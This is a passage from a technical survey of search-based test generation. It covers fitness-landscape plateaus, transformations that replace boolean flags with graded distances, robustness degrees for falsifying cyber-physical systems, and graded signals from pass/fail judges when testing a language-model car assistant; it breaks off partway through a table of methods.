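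The evidence for the three causes is uneven. Private methods contained 46% of hard branches and only 6% of easy ones, and exceptions show a similar contrast. The comparisons with zero made up 54% of hard branches but also 48% of easy ones. Flags therefore explain much of why the landscapes are flat, but they don't by themselves explain why some flat branches are so much harder than others. That difference also depends on how rarely a random test gives the flag the value needed to take the branch.

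All of this is correlation. The study didn't remove the flags from a set of classes and run the search again.

### The same measurements on web services

*Causes and Effects of Fitness Landscapes in System Test Generation*, published in 2025, repeated the exercise on whole applications, using 23 web services totaling about 471,000 lines of code. Here, a test is a series of network requests and can't call an inner function directly. The researchers used the tool EvoMaster with the search algorithm MIO, which keeps a separate small population for each branch. Walks and searches each had 1,000 steps, and the researchers ran both 30 times on every service.

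This study found more plateaus and less information than the earlier study of Java classes. The neutral start took up 98% of the walk for hard branches, compared with 52% in the earlier study, and 65% for easy branches, compared with 11%. Information content for easy branches was 0.099, compared with 0.401. The correlations with success mostly had the same sign as before and were stronger.

| Measure | Correlation with success, Java classes | Correlation with success, web services |
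|---|---|---|
| Information content | 0.488 | 0.60 |
| Partial information content | 0.476 | 0.59 |
| Neutrality volume | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| Neutrality distance | −0.34 | −0.58 |
| Autocorrelation | 0.04 | −0.58 |
| Density-basin information | −0.481 | 0.60 |

Part of the extra flatness comes from how web services work. A request runs only the code behind the address it is sent to, so it can't affect branches behind other addresses. In one service with 168 branches, each test in a walk affected between 12 and 90 of them, and the rest scored zero at that step. Two requests may also have to refer to the same stored record before anything interesting happens, and random changes seldom keep their references matched.

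But part of it comes from the scoring. The web-service study used the branch distance alone, without an approach level, so it had fewer possible scores. The sample is also lopsided, since 3,621 of the 7,029 branches analysed belong to a single program, the grammar checker LanguageTool, where the neutral start took up 99% of the average walk. Averaged service by service, the figure is 82%, which is still very flat but less extreme than the averages across all branches.

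The researchers also left out 2,008 branches that tests had reached but never covered, a choice that works in the opposite direction. Most of these branches came from true/false conditions and checks for missing values. Some are impossible to cover, such as safety checks for missing values that the compiler adds and that no outside request can trigger. Others may just be very hard to cover, and leaving them out makes the landscape look easier to search than it is.

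The last row of the table shows that the two studies disagree on density-basin information. The earlier study reported an average of 0.96 for hard branches and interpreted high values as a sign of flatness, while the web-service study got 0.002 for its hard branches. This surprised the later researchers, so they rechecked all their code and wrote to the original authors, who no longer had the raw data.

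The formula printed in both papers fits the later figures better. It gives 0 for a walk that never changes, and it gets close to 1 only if level stretches, steady climbs and steady falls are about equally common, which can't happen in a landscape made mostly of plateaus. The earlier values would make sense if they were one minus the formula's result, which would also explain why the correlation changed sign. This is only a guess, but the main finding doesn't depend on it, because the other measures also indicate plateaus.

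Despite these plateaus, MIO did better than the random walk on 22 of the 23 services. It covered 47% of the lines of code on average, compared with 31% for the random walk, and sent fewer requests. The comparison doesn't show how much of this advantage came from the fitness function, which the researchers credit, because MIO also generates new random tests and keeps an archive of earlier ones, whereas a random walk only drifts away from its starting point.

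### Crossover, hill climbing and flat ground

Aleti, Moser and Grunske (2017), in *Analysing the fitness landscape of search-based software testing problems*, similarly found that the main problem was the number of plateaus, not the number of local optima. They also used EvoSuite, but they took their measurements during a genetic search instead of on a random walk, and each input was a whole suite of tests. The fitness of a suite is the sum of the distances for all the branches in a class. Plateaus were the main problem even though one might expect this sum to be less flat than the score for a single branch, since it changes whenever any part of it does (unless changes cancel out).

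They also found that crossover brought no benefit. This makes sense on a plateau, where the search has to pick the parents by lottery.

Mark Harman and Phil McMinn (2010) asked when crossover should help in *A Theoretical and Empirical Study of Search-Based Testing*. In their theory, it should help with branches where fitness improves as separate blocks of the input become correct, as in the Royal Road functions. Suppose a branch needs a valid address and a valid card number, and the score improves when either one is right. If one parent has the address and another has the card number, crossover can produce a child with both. The search then doesn't have to find both in the same test, which helps when each is hard to find.

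Their experiments on real-world programs fitted the theory. Genetic search did better on branches of this kind, while hill climbing generally did better on the others and needed fewer tests. Their hill climber changes one variable at a time and lengthens its step after each success. If it starts a million away from 42, it moves by 1, then 2, then 4 and so on, and reaches 42 in a few hundred tests at most. A genetic search on the same slope has to maintain a whole population, although comparing one input with its neighbours would be enough to find the right direction. Because each method did better on some branches, Harman and McMinn combined them in a memetic algorithm, a genetic search that also uses hill climbing to improve members of its population.

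On a plateau both advantages disappear, so a tester gains little by switching from one method to the other.

The size of each change can still matter. EvoMaster uses no crossover, and its developers had earlier got significantly better results with hypermutation, which changes more of a test at once. The web-service study suggests that the plateaus may explain this improvement. This is consistent with the exact results for the needle problem, where a higher mutation rate also shortened the search.

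## How software testing tools replaced true/false conditions with graded ones

Changing the search method helps little on a plateau, so software engineers have tried to remove the plateau. They rewrite the program so that the search can still use the numbers that determine a flag's value. In *Testability Transformation*, Harman defines such a rewriting as one where any set of tests that meets the testing goal (such as reaching every branch) on the new program also meets it on the old one. If the rewriting changes the branches, the tester may have to restate the goal as well.

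Under this definition, the rewritten program doesn't have to behave exactly as the original did, because the tester generates tests with it and then throws it away. A tester who uses one score to guide a search and another to decide what failed has similar freedom. A tool that tries to cover a whole application at once has less, because every line is a target and a rewriting that helps with one branch may remove or alter another. For that reason, *Enhancing Search-Based Testing With Testability Transformations For Existing APIs* (Arcuri and Galeotti, 2021) keeps the program's behaviour unchanged.

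### Putting the comparison back

The simplest repair replaces the flag with the comparison that produced it. Suppose a program contains these lines:

```
boolean isAnswer = (x == 42);
x = x + 1;
if (isAnswer) { /* target */ }
```

The transformed version is:

```
int oldX = x;
x = x + 1;
if (oldX == 42) { /* target */ }
```

The branch distance again falls as the starting value gets closer to 42. The copy `oldX` is necessary because the program changes *x* before it reaches the condition. Without the copy, the search would move toward a starting value of 41, which does not reach the target in the original program.

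A 2004 paper by Harman and others sorted flags (true/false variables) by difficulty and gave transformations that turn a harder kind into an easier one until no flag remains. In 2011, Li and Fraser built on that work in *Bytecode Testability Transformation* and tried an automatic version on a small program with two flags in one method. To reach the target, a search had to find the one value of *y*, out of about four million, that worked for a given *x*. The search failed in all 30 runs on the original program and succeeded in all 30 on the transformed one.

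### Flags set inside loops

A loop can set a flag too, and then there is no single comparison to put back. This code checks whether every number in a list is zero:

```
boolean allZero = true;
for (int n : numbers)
    if (n != 0) allZero = false;
if (allZero) { /* target */ }
```

The lists 3, 0, 5 and 0, 0, 5 both make the flag false, although the second is closer to making it true. A rewritten loop can add up the distances from zero as it runs, which gives 8 for the first list and 5 for the second. It could also count the numbers that aren't zero, but that score is coarser because changing 5 to 4 wouldn't improve it.

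Binkley, Harman and Lakhotia (2011) built *FlagRemover*, a tool that turns programs with such loops into equivalent programs without flags, so that existing search tools can handle them. They tested it on open-source code, industrial code and problems designed to be hard, and report that it was effective and efficient. The designed problems show that the repair can work, but they don't show how often ordinary programs need it.

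### Flags passed between methods

In Java, one method often computes a flag and another uses it. Li and Fraser handle this by changing every true/false value in the compiled code to a whole number. Positive numbers mean true, negative ones mean false, and the size of the number gives the distance. Their tool records the distance at each comparison and uses it when the program next assigns a true/false value. It also changes the methods' parameter and return types so the numbers can pass between methods. If the program sets a flag only when some condition holds, the tool adds the missing "else" branch to record how close the condition came to holding.

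Compiled code also contains flags that no programmer wrote. Java compares two decimal numbers in two steps, first reducing the comparison to −1, 0 or 1 and then testing that result. For a condition such as `x > 251.63`, this discards how far *x* is from 251.63. The tool keeps the difference between the two numbers instead. Li and Fraser tested this on a target that requires *x* to lie between 251.63 and 251.69, and again the search went from succeeding in none of 30 runs to succeeding in all 30.

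The extra bookkeeping slows every test. Li and Fraser report that running time increased by 25% to 95% on their four small examples, but they appear to have divided the increase by the new running time. Relative to the old time, the increases range from about a third to twentyfold.

They then tried the transformation on 69 classes from open-source libraries. On average, a run with it had a 53% chance of covering more branches than a run without it, counting ties as half, so 50% would mean no difference. Much of the gain in one library came from `DoubleMetaphone`, a class that encodes words by their sound. Its average coverage rose from 386.8 to 402.5 of 502 branches.

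The transformation improved the fitness function, but it also changed which inputs a single mutation was likely to reach, and coverage fell slightly in some classes as a result. EvoSuite mutates a method's true/false input by drawing a new random value. After the transformation, that input is a number, and EvoSuite usually changes numbers by at most 20. A search that starts with a large positive number may therefore never reach the negative number it needs for "false".

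Lin, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Recovering Fitness Gradients for Interprocedural Boolean Flags in Search-Based Testing*, do not change the program's types and instead collect the distances while it runs. In one of their examples, a method returns true if a value lies within 10,000 of zero, and a test must make it return false to reach the target. The values 99 and 999 both give true, but 999 is closer to the limit. Their tool, an extension of EvoSuite, finds every path through the called method that would return the required answer. It measures how close the test came to each path and combines the results. If the called method depends on a flag from a third method, the tool repeats the process there.

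To combine *k* distances, they use the harmonic mean:

combined distance = *k* / (1/*d*₁ + 1/*d*₂ + … + 1/*d*ₖ)

The harmonic mean of the distances 0.99 and 1.5 is about 1.19. EvoSuite normally keeps only the smallest distance, so if the search can't improve on 0.99, it gets no further guidance. With the harmonic mean, reducing 1.5 to 1.2 still lowers the combined distance, to about 1.08. The smallest distance has the most influence, and if any distance reaches zero, the combined distance is also zero.

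Lin and colleagues tested this on 807 methods that used flags from other methods, taken from 150 Java projects. Average coverage rose from 47.9% to 51.1% with a limit of 100 seconds per run. The search completed fewer rounds in that time, about 499 instead of 681, and on some methods the slowdown outweighed the better guidance. In one such case, the new tool was behind at 100 seconds, level at 200 and ahead at 250.

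### Booleans with more than two values

*Encoding the Certainty of Boolean Variables* (Vogl, Schweikl and Fraser, 2021) also replaces true and false with whole numbers, called Certainty Booleans. A number above zero means true, and zero or below means false. If a method checks whether a list is empty, a list of ten items and a list of one both give false, but the list of ten gets a lower number because it is further from empty.

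AND takes the smaller of two values, OR takes the larger, and NOT turns *c* into 1 − *c*. For example, if two true conditions with values 5 and 2 are joined by AND, the result is 2, because making the weaker one false makes the whole condition false. The sign of the result always gives the original true/false answer, so the program behaves as before.

Vogl and colleagues account for every condition leading to an assignment, whereas earlier work considered only the immediate one. They also keep updating the certainty value after the assignment. One of their examples is a method that starts by assuming every number in a list is positive and changes its answer to false if it finds one that isn't. It returns true for both [2021, 31415] and [3, 1]. The second list is much closer to a false answer, and the certainty value reflects this even though the program never runs the line that would change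 the answer.

They tested the method on 57 complex Java classes, not chosen for containing flags, and gave each run ten minutes. Overall coverage rose from 77% to 78%, but most of that rise is rounding. The average change per class was 0.2 percentage points, and the median was zero.

`DoubleMetaphone` again gained the most, going from 69% to 79%. One of its methods combines four conditions into one flag, which the class then passes to several other methods. At the other extreme, a class with no flags lost two points, because the extra measurements cut the number of statements the search could run from about 2.2 million to 1.6 million.

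The transformation made the landscape less flat in places. Vogl and colleagues took the same random-walk measurements as Albunian and colleagues, on branches that the search covered in some runs but not in others. Partial information content rose on 220 of these branches, and their success rate went up by 17 points on average. But only 1,761 of the 11,268 branches were in this group. The search covered the rest either every time or never, with or without the transformation.

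### Distances for library calls

Programs also call standard libraries, for instance to convert text into a number or a date. If the text can't be converted, the call throws an exception and the test may go no further. Arcuri and Galeotti replace such calls with versions that return the same result, or throw the same exception, but also measure how far the text was from being convertible.

For whole numbers, their measure compares each character's numeric code with that of the nearest character allowed in that position. The code for a colon is one higher than the code for 9, so a colon is one step from a digit.

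| Text | Result of the original call | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| ab | exception | 81 |
| 1b | exception | 41 |
| 1: | exception | 1 |
| 12 | the number 12 | 0 |

A date works the same way. In the format 2019-10-14, the first four characters must be digits, the fifth a hyphen, and so on.

Even with a graded score, building a date one character at a time is slow, so Arcuri and Galeotti added input tracking. EvoMaster sends an unusual piece of text, such as `evomaster_0_input`, and checks whether it appears in library calls. If it arrives unchanged at a call that expects a date, the search generates dates for that input from then on.

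Together, graded distances and input tracking significantly raised line coverage on four of the nine open-source web services tested, with 30 runs of 100,000 requests each. The largest rise was on the grammar checker LanguageTool, from 18.6% to 38.7%. Graded distances alone raised its average from 4,864 covered lines to 6,821, and adding input tracking raised it to 10,156, so the distances account for a little over a third of the gain. The average number of faults found in LanguageTool rose from 8 to 56. Higher coverage didn't always reveal more faults, though. On a smaller service, coverage rose from 60% to 80% while the average number of faults found fell slightly, from 11.0 to 10.4.

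On a tenth service, from an industrial partner, coverage went from 0.8% to 11.5% and the average number of faults from 38.0 to 44.6. Graded distances alone made no difference. A third-party library was rejecting badly formatted requests before they reached the company's own code, and the distances didn't guide the search through that library. The whole gain came from input tracking, which in effect supplied the format to use.

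### How often flags were the obstacle

The studies differ in what they sampled, but in each of them coverage stayed the same for a good part of the sample.

| Study | Sample | Coverage rose | No difference | Coverage fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Fraser | 69 library classes | 28 | 26 | 15 |
| Lin and colleagues | 807 methods with flags from other methods | 255 | 502 | 50 |
| Vogl and colleagues | 57 complex classes | 8 | 42 | 7 |
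| Arcuri and Galeotti | 9 open-source web services | 4 | 5 | 0 |

(The last two rows count only statistically significant changes, while the first two count any difference.)

Lin and colleagues examined their unchanged cases. In 193 methods, neither tool covered anything, because EvoSuite couldn't create the object it needed to call the method. In another 63, both tools covered everything within five seconds. A better distance can't help in either situation, because it helps only when the search can reach the flag and the required value is too rare to find by chance.

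Their sample also favoured the repair. They found 9,306 methods that used flags from other methods but left out all but 807, mostly because EvoSuite would have struggled to build the inputs or couldn't measure the code that produced the flag. The average gain of 3.2 points therefore applies to methods where the repair had a reasonable chance of working.

Estimates of how common flags are depend on how researchers count them. Those 9,306 methods are 11.8% of all the methods with branches in the 150 projects. In the classes Vogl and colleagues studied, about 17% of branches depended on true/false values. Albunian and colleagues found a much higher share, roughly half, for comparisons with zero. The difference is probably because Vogl and colleagues counted ordinary numerical tests separately, although the samples also differ.

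Li and Fraser, and Vogl and colleagues, concluded that flags were less common than they had expected, while Lin and colleagues call the problem prevalent. Both descriptions are compatible with the numbers, since a flag can appear in one method in eight and be the main obstacle in far fewer. Li and Fraser, and Lin and colleagues, each suggest running an ordinary search first and adding the extra measurements only where it gets stuck, which is probably the sensible policy. Removing flags has not solved every problem. Arcuri, Zhang and Galeotti (2023), in *Advanced White-Box Heuristics for Search-Based Fuzzing of REST APIs*, still describe several open challenges that limit coverage and fault finding in web services.

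### From program code to a language model

All these repairs rely on a comparison that contains more information than its true/false result. The program compares *x* with 42, the length of a list with zero, or a character with the ones allowed, and then keeps only the result. Some comparisons have no finer information to recover. Java can check whether two variables refer to the same object, for example, but there are no degrees of being the same object. Li and Fraser's tool can give such a check only its highest or lowest value, so it still has two outcomes. The repairs also require the tester to have enough access to the code to rewrite it, measure it as it runs or replace a call.

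When a language model is behind an interface, as in the car assistant, a tester only partly meets these conditions. If the judge is a rule that the restaurant must have a rating of at least 4, the simplest repair is to replace the verdict with the rating. The tester can also apply the methods above to ordinary code around the model, such as a filter that removes restaurants with low ratings, if they have access to that code.

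A judge that is a language model may also compute finer information than it reports. Before it outputs "pass" or "fail", it computes a probability for each word, and two replies with the same verdict can have very different probabilities. The verdict hides this difference, as a flag does, but a tester may be able to recover some of it, for instance by asking the judge for a grade. The recovered number is less trustworthy than a Certainty Boolean, because the sign of a Certainty Boolean always matches the original true or false, while a judge's grade may not match its earlier verdict.

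The comparison with program code does not hold for what happens between the request and the reply. For a branch, a testing tool can list the conditions that an input must satisfy to reach the target, and the approach level counts how many remain. Nobody has such a list for the failure in which the assistant invents a restaurant. The model has no line of code that determines when to invent one, and it performs much the same arithmetic for every request. Even with full access to the model's billions of numbers, a tester would have no known sequence of conditions that leads to the failure.

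The judge's grade describes the reply but doesn't show how to change the request. A small change to the request may also cause a large change in the grade. If the judge gives every acceptable reply the top grade, the search is still on a plateau, much like a search for a branch inside a private method that no test has called yet.

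## Graded scores for physical and driving systems

A car that must stay below 120 comes closer to failing if it reaches 119 than if it reaches 60. The speed and the limit are both numbers, so nobody has to judge how close it came. Cars, aircraft and other computer-controlled machines often fail by crossing such a limit, so testers can get a graded score without rewriting code. These scores often help a search, but plateaus can return when a requirement involves more than one smoothly changing number.

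### The robustness degree

To compute a margin automatically, testers first write the requirement in a formal language, usually signal temporal logic. A signal is a quantity recorded over time, such as a car's speed. Testers build the requirement from comparisons, such as "speed is at most 120", using "and", "or", "not" and phrases about time, such as "always during the first 20 seconds".

For any recorded run, such a requirement is either true or false. It also has a robustness degree, the signed margin by which the run satisfies or violates it. A positive value means that the run passed, and a negative one means that it failed. Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, give the standard definition, which builds the margin up from its parts:

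| Requirement | Robustness degree |
|---|---|
| Speed is at most 120 | 120 − speed |
| Not A | the margin of A with its sign reversed |
| A and B | the smaller of the two margins |
| A or B | the larger of the two margins |
| A always, during some period | the smallest margin of A in that period |
| A at some point in the period | the largest margin of A in that period |

"And" and "or" combine margins just as they combine Certainty Booleans. "Always" works like an "and" across every moment. (The formal definition uses the infimum, or greatest lower bound, because a continuous signal can approach that value without reaching it.) "If A, then B" means "not A, or B".

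The name comes from a guarantee that Peltomäki and Porres (2025) explain in *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models*. If the robustness degree is 5, any other run gets the same verdict as long as its signals always differ from the recorded ones by less than 5.

### A speed limit for an automatic transmission

A common benchmark in this field is a simulated car with an automatic transmission. In the version that Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues use, the tester controls the throttle (0 to 100) and the brake (0 to 325) for 50 seconds. An input is a list of ten numbers, seven throttle settings and three brake settings at evenly spaced times, and the program fills in the values between them. The speed must stay at or below 120 for the first 20 seconds, so:

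robustness degree = smallest value of (120 − speed) in the first 20 seconds = 120 − top speed in that time

Full throttle at the first three settings and none afterwards takes the car to 119.6, a near miss with a robustness degree of about +0.4. (The car exceeds 120 soon afterwards, but by then the 20 seconds are over.) Full throttle throughout takes it to 120.2, a failure with a robustness degree of about −0.2. A pass/fail score would give the first input the same score as leaving the car parked.

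The margin measures how close the car's behaviour is to failing, not how close the input is to one that causes a failure. These two inputs differ by the throttle's whole range in four of their ten numbers, but the top speeds differ by only 0.6. So a small margin doesn't guarantee that a small change to the input will cause a failure.

### Gears, block diagrams and masked margins

The same model also outputs the car's gear. A requirement never to enter fourth gear has no useful margin, because being in third gear doesn't show how close the car is to changing up. On requirements about gears, Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues found that the robustness degree stayed at fixed levels such as 0.5.

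Requirements that apply only in a certain gear have the same problem. In *Two-Layered Falsification of Hybrid Systems Guided by Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Zhang, Ernst and colleagues (2018) tested the rule that speed must be at least 20 in third gear. Until the car reaches third gear, the score gives the search no guidance, much as with a branch inside a private method that no test has called.

The way engineers write a requirement can also create a plateau. Eddeland, Smallbone and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Temporal Logic Falsification with Specification Transformation and Valued Booleans*, worked with block diagrams that output 1 while a requirement holds and 0 when it doesn't. A search that uses only this output faces the flag problem again. Their tool traces the diagram backwards and recovers the original comparisons where it can. They used it to translate 94 requirements for two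 models at Volvo.

Taking the minimum can hide progress even when every part of a requirement has a good margin. Suppose speed must stay below 120 and engine speed below 4,500 revolutions per minute, and a test peaks at 100 and 3,000. The margins are 20 and 1,500, so the robustness degree is 20. If the next test raises the peak engine speed to 4,400, the engine-speed margin falls to 100, but the robustness degree is still 20 and doesn't reflect that the test came much closer to breaking the second limit.

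The choice of units also affects which margin is hidden. If the tester measures engine speed in thousands of revolutions, the first test's margins become 20 and 1.5, and the vehicle's speed is now hidden. Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, call this the scale problem. It also affects "or", where the larger margin hides the smaller one. Their search avoids combining the margins by working on one condition at a time, and it favours the one whose margin has been falling fastest relative to its own earlier values. Changing the units made almost no difference to its results.

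Dividing each margin by its possible range seems a simpler fix, but the result depends on whether this is done before or after the margins are combined. In an example from Peltomäki and Porres, a car must either keep its speed below 50 for ten seconds or exceed an engine speed of 2,700 rpm at some point in 30 seconds. Its speed peaks at 5 and its engine speed at 1,000 rpm, so the margins are 45 and −1,700, and "or" takes the larger one, 45. Dividing 45 by 2,100, the largest margin either condition can have, gives 0.02, which wrongly suggests that the car almost failed. Peltomäki and Porres instead divide by 50, the largest possible margin for the speed condition, and get 0.9. The score still doesn't reflect the engine speed, because their method picks the larger margin before rescaling.

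### Adding margins instead of taking the smallest

Additive semantics is another way to combine margins. For two conditions that both hold, with margins *x* and *y*, the combined score is:

1 / (1/*x* + 1/*y*)

This is half the harmonic mean that Lin and colleagues used for flags, so the smaller margin again has the most influence. In the example with two limits, it gives 19.7 for the first test and 16.7 for the second, so the search can now detect the rise in engine speed. "Always" combines the margins at every moment in the same way, so a run that nearly fails twice scores as closer to failure than a run that nearly fails once.

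This can also backfire when a run almost fails once but is very safe the rest of the time, because the long safe stretch can outweigh the close call in the score.

Eddeland and colleagues compared the additive score with the standard one and with a pass/fail score of 100 for a pass and −100 for a failure. They used the same search method throughout, simulated annealing, which is a form of hill climbing that sometimes accepts a worse input. Keeping the method fixed isolated the effect of the score, which comparisons between whole tools can't do. They gave each combination 20 runs of up to 1,000 simulations. The table gives the number of runs that found a failure in some of their harder settings.

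| Requirement | Standard | Additive | Pass/fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine speed reaches 2,000 within 30 seconds | 19 | 20 | 3 |
| Fuel mixture stays within 17% of its target | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Car never enters fourth gear | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| After a gear change, the car stays in that gear for a while | 12 | 4 | 13 |
| Car never follows a given sequence of gears | 4 | 15 | 4 |
| Engine speed stays below a limit in fourth gear at 45–50 throttle | 0 | 19 | 0 |

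Both graded scores clearly beat the pass/fail score on the first two requirements, which concern smoothly changing numbers. Grading made no difference on the plain gear requirement.

The gear sequence is more surprising, since gears have no margins of their own. Under the standard score, every run that gets any part of the sequence wrong has the same value, so the score is really pass/fail, and it found exactly as many failures. The additive score grows with the total time spent in the wrong gear, which gives the search something to reduce. (The printed formula appears to be missing a "not", but only this reading fits the discussion of the results.)

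Neither graded score is always best, and the additive one did worst of the three scores on the requirement to stay in gear. Eddeland and colleagues conclude that the best choice depends on both the requirement and the system, so it is hard to make in advance. They also note that earlier work had overlooked the pass/fail baseline.

(In another of their tables, for a signal converter, the pass/fail score appears to beat the standard one by 20 runs to 12. Two rows there seem to have their columns in reverse order, because they contradict the results for one part of the same requirement.)

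### Searching regions of the input space

Zhang, Ernst and colleagues kept the standard score and changed how the search spreads its effort. They divided the car's 30 seconds into five stages and the possible throttle and brake settings into 15 regions. A plan consists of one region for each stage, so the possible plans form a tree. Monte Carlo tree search, a method known from computer Go, chooses which branch to extend next. It favours branches that have given low robustness degrees and branches it has seldom tried. A hill climber then spends 5 to 15 seconds looking for the best exact settings within the chosen regions, and its result becomes the branch's score.

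This helps with requirements that a search can violate only by doing two opposite things in order. For example, one requirement was that speed stays below 100 for 29 seconds or stays above 65 in the last second. To violate it, the car has to reach 100 and then brake hard. The table shows the number of successes in ten runs, with a separate figure for each of three hill climbing methods.

| Requirement | Random search | Hill climbing alone | With tree search |
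|---|---|---|---|
| Speed below 100, or above 65 at the end | 0 | 4, 0, 0 | 7, 7, 8 |
| Engine never drops from 4,770 to 600 within a second | 0 | 3, 0, 3 | 9, 7, 7 |
| Speed at least 20 in third gear | 10 | 6, 10, 0 | 10, 10, 9 |
| Fuel mixture never off by over 1% for four seconds | 10 | 3, 0, 6 | 7, 2, 8 |

Tree search helped most on the first two requirements, where random search found nothing. On the last one, random search beat every guided method. Tree search made its gains on the hard requirements while visiting at most 40 of the tree's 813,616 possible nodes.

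### A language model as the search method

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues replaced the usual optimiser with a language model. Their tool, LLM-Falsifier, queries the model for one input, simulates the system with that input and computes the robustness degree. If the value is negative, the search ends. Otherwise, the tool adds the input and its score to the prompt, which holds the ten most recent attempts, and queries the model again.

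The prompt also includes information that an ordinary optimiser can't use: the requirement, the names of the inputs and outputs, output values from each run, and the critical time, which is the moment that determined the robustness degree. For the near miss with the speed limit, the critical time is 20 seconds, when the speed was 119.6.

They tested LLM-Falsifier with OpenAI's GPT-5 mini on 21 requirements from a 2025 competition for falsification tools, with ten runs on each. It ranked first on 14, including two ties. The ranking is by number of successful runs, then by the average number of simulations those runs needed. To save money, they limited LLM-Falsifier to 100 simulations per run, while the competition allowed 1,500.

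On six of those 14 requirements, including the speed limit, the first simulation in every run produced a failure. The prompt contains no scores at that point, so the robustness degree can't have contributed. For the speed limit, the model only had to infer that full throttle and no braking make a car go fast. The model was like the tester in the needle problem who has a good hunch about where to look.

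The researchers compared four versions of the prompt, each adding something to the one before, to find out which information mattered. They used the smaller GPT-5 nano for this comparison. The table shows successful runs, with the average number of simulations in brackets. The middle column combines four requirements that limit the car's speed as long as its engine speed stays low.

| Prompt contains | Speed limit (10 runs) | Speed limits at low engine speed (40 runs) | Distances between cars (10 runs) |
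|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs as bare numbers, and scores | 9 (25.2) | 28 | 10 (12.0) |
| + requirement and signal names | 10 (1.4) | 38 | 5 (59.0) |
| + output values | 10 (1.4) | 40 | 4 (49.5) |
| + critical time | 10 (1.2) | 40 | 7 (29.0) |

Names and output values made a large difference on the transmission. But on the last requirement, about a line of cars chasing one another, the bare numbers worked best, so extra information can also distract.

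The value of the score is harder to determine, because all four versions include it. The competition's figures for random search allow a rough estimate for the middle column. Random search needed between 59 and 251 simulations on average for these four requirements, so with a limit of 100 it would succeed in about 23 of 40 runs. The bare prompt succeeded in 28, which is not much better. (Competitors could choose how to represent the inputs, so the two figures may not be strictly comparable.)

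On the speed limit, random search never found a failure, while the bare prompt found one in nine runs out of ten. This seems to favour the score more, but full throttle and no brake set every input to an extreme value, which a language model might try without any guidance. On one requirement for a neural network controller, the bare prompt succeeded on its first attempt in every run, with neither names nor scores to guide it, while random search never succeeded.

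Testing a prompt that includes the names and output values but only a pass/fail result would help settle the question. It wouldn't fully remove the graded information, though, because a model given a limit of 120 and a speed of 119.6 can calculate the margin.

The language model did badly where the score was flat. On two of the gear requirements, it found no failures within its 100 simulations. Random search, with up to 1,500 simulations, found a failure in one run out of ten for one requirement and three out of ten for the other. A competing tool, FReaK, found a failure in every run and needed fewer than ten simulations on average. It learns an approximate model of the car from recorded runs and uses that model to calculate promising inputs, so it uses information from the car's behaviour as well as the score.

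Using fewer simulations doesn't necessarily make a search faster, either. GPT-5 mini took about 82 seconds per attempt on the transmission model, so using it is worthwhile only if simulations are slow or expensive.

### Distance and time to collision

For self-driving cars, the usual margin is the smallest distance between the car and anything it might hit. Another is the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. If two cars are 20 metres apart and the gap is shrinking by 10 metres per second, the time to collision is two seconds. The two measures can conflict. For example, a car that creeps past a parked van with half a metre to spare is close to the van but in little danger.

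*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler et al., 2026) uses a score of this kind in a genetic search and leaves the final verdict to a separate pass/fail judge. In one scenario, a pedestrian crosses in front of the car, and the search varies the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed, and the distance at which the pedestrian sets off. SimFusion runs a test in a fast, simple simulator when it predicts that a slower, more realistic one would give the same verdict. It found 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as a search that used only the realistic simulator. This result supports its way of choosing simulators, but it doesn't show how much the distance score helps, because all the compared methods used the same fitness function.

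Guided searches have beaten random testing in some studies but not in others. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) describes earlier work in which fitness functions designed for junctions and motorways produced more varied and safety-relevant tests than random testing did. *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024), by Luca Giamattei and colleagues, repeats a study that had combined reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards which actions to take, with a search for many goals at once. The original study found that this combination beat random testing, but the repeat did not. Giamattei and colleagues then redesigned the learning program to suit the driving task better, and it beat random testing. A poorly designed guided search can therefore fail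 to beat random testing even on a task where guidance can help.

### When random search is good enough

In the competition results that Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues report, random search found a failure in every run on 12 of the 21 requirements. On ten of those 12, it needed fewer than 100 simulations on average. If a simulation takes a second, there is little reason to use anything more complicated. If it takes several minutes, a more efficient method can save a tester hours. On one of the transmission requirements, random search needed 251 simulations and LLM-Falsifier needed 5.

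How common failures are can depend on how the tester represents the inputs. Peltomäki and Porres left all four gear requirements out of their evaluation as too easy, because random search could violate each one within 75 tests in more than half of its runs. In the competition figures, random search mostly failed to violate two of these same requirements, even with 1,500 simulations. Peltomäki and Porres build the throttle and brake signals from constant five-second pieces, so the settings can jump. A different choice of signal shape is the most likely reason for the difference in results.

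Guided search helps more when failures are rare. Waga (2020), in *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Robustness-Guided Black-Box Checking*, compared random and guided search inside the same testing tool, which learns a simplified model of the system as it runs. On average, a genetic search guided by the robustness degree found violations of more requirements than random search did. Waga's explanation is that random testing tends to miss rare failures.

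Random search also does better when the graded score leads the search away from failures. Eddeland and colleagues demonstrated this with a small system that has two inputs between 0 and 1 and fails only if both reach a threshold. Everywhere else, the graded score improves as the inputs approach zero. With a threshold of 0.9 and either of two graded scores, the search found a failure in 3 of 20 runs. With the pass/fail score, it found one in all 20 runs, after 373 simulations on average.

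Independent random draws would have done better still. The failing corner covers 1% of the inputs, so random draws need only about 100 tests on average to hit it. With a threshold of 0.7, the pass/fail search took 118 simulations, while random draws need about 11. Eddeland and colleagues treat their pass/fail baseline as equivalent to random testing, but simulated annealing usually moves from its current input instead of drawing a fresh one, which probably explains why it was slower. A graded score that beats this baseline may still be slower than true random search, so testers need to compare it with both.

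## Getting a graded signal from a pass/fail judge

A tester can subtract a car's speed from the limit to see how close it came to failing, but a judge's pass/fail ruling on whether a reply was helpful gives no such margin. Suppose the car assistant answers one request with "Trattoria Pizzeria is Italian and rated 4.5. Shall I start the route?" and a similar one with "Trattoria Pizzeria. Anything else?" Both replies pass because they name a suitable place, but the second is closer to failing. A tester can get a number that might show this difference in five ways.

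| Method | What it needs | What it produces | Cost per request | It gives no guidance when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a grade | A judge that can use a scale | A grade, such as 1 to 10 | One judge call | Neighbouring requests get the same grade |
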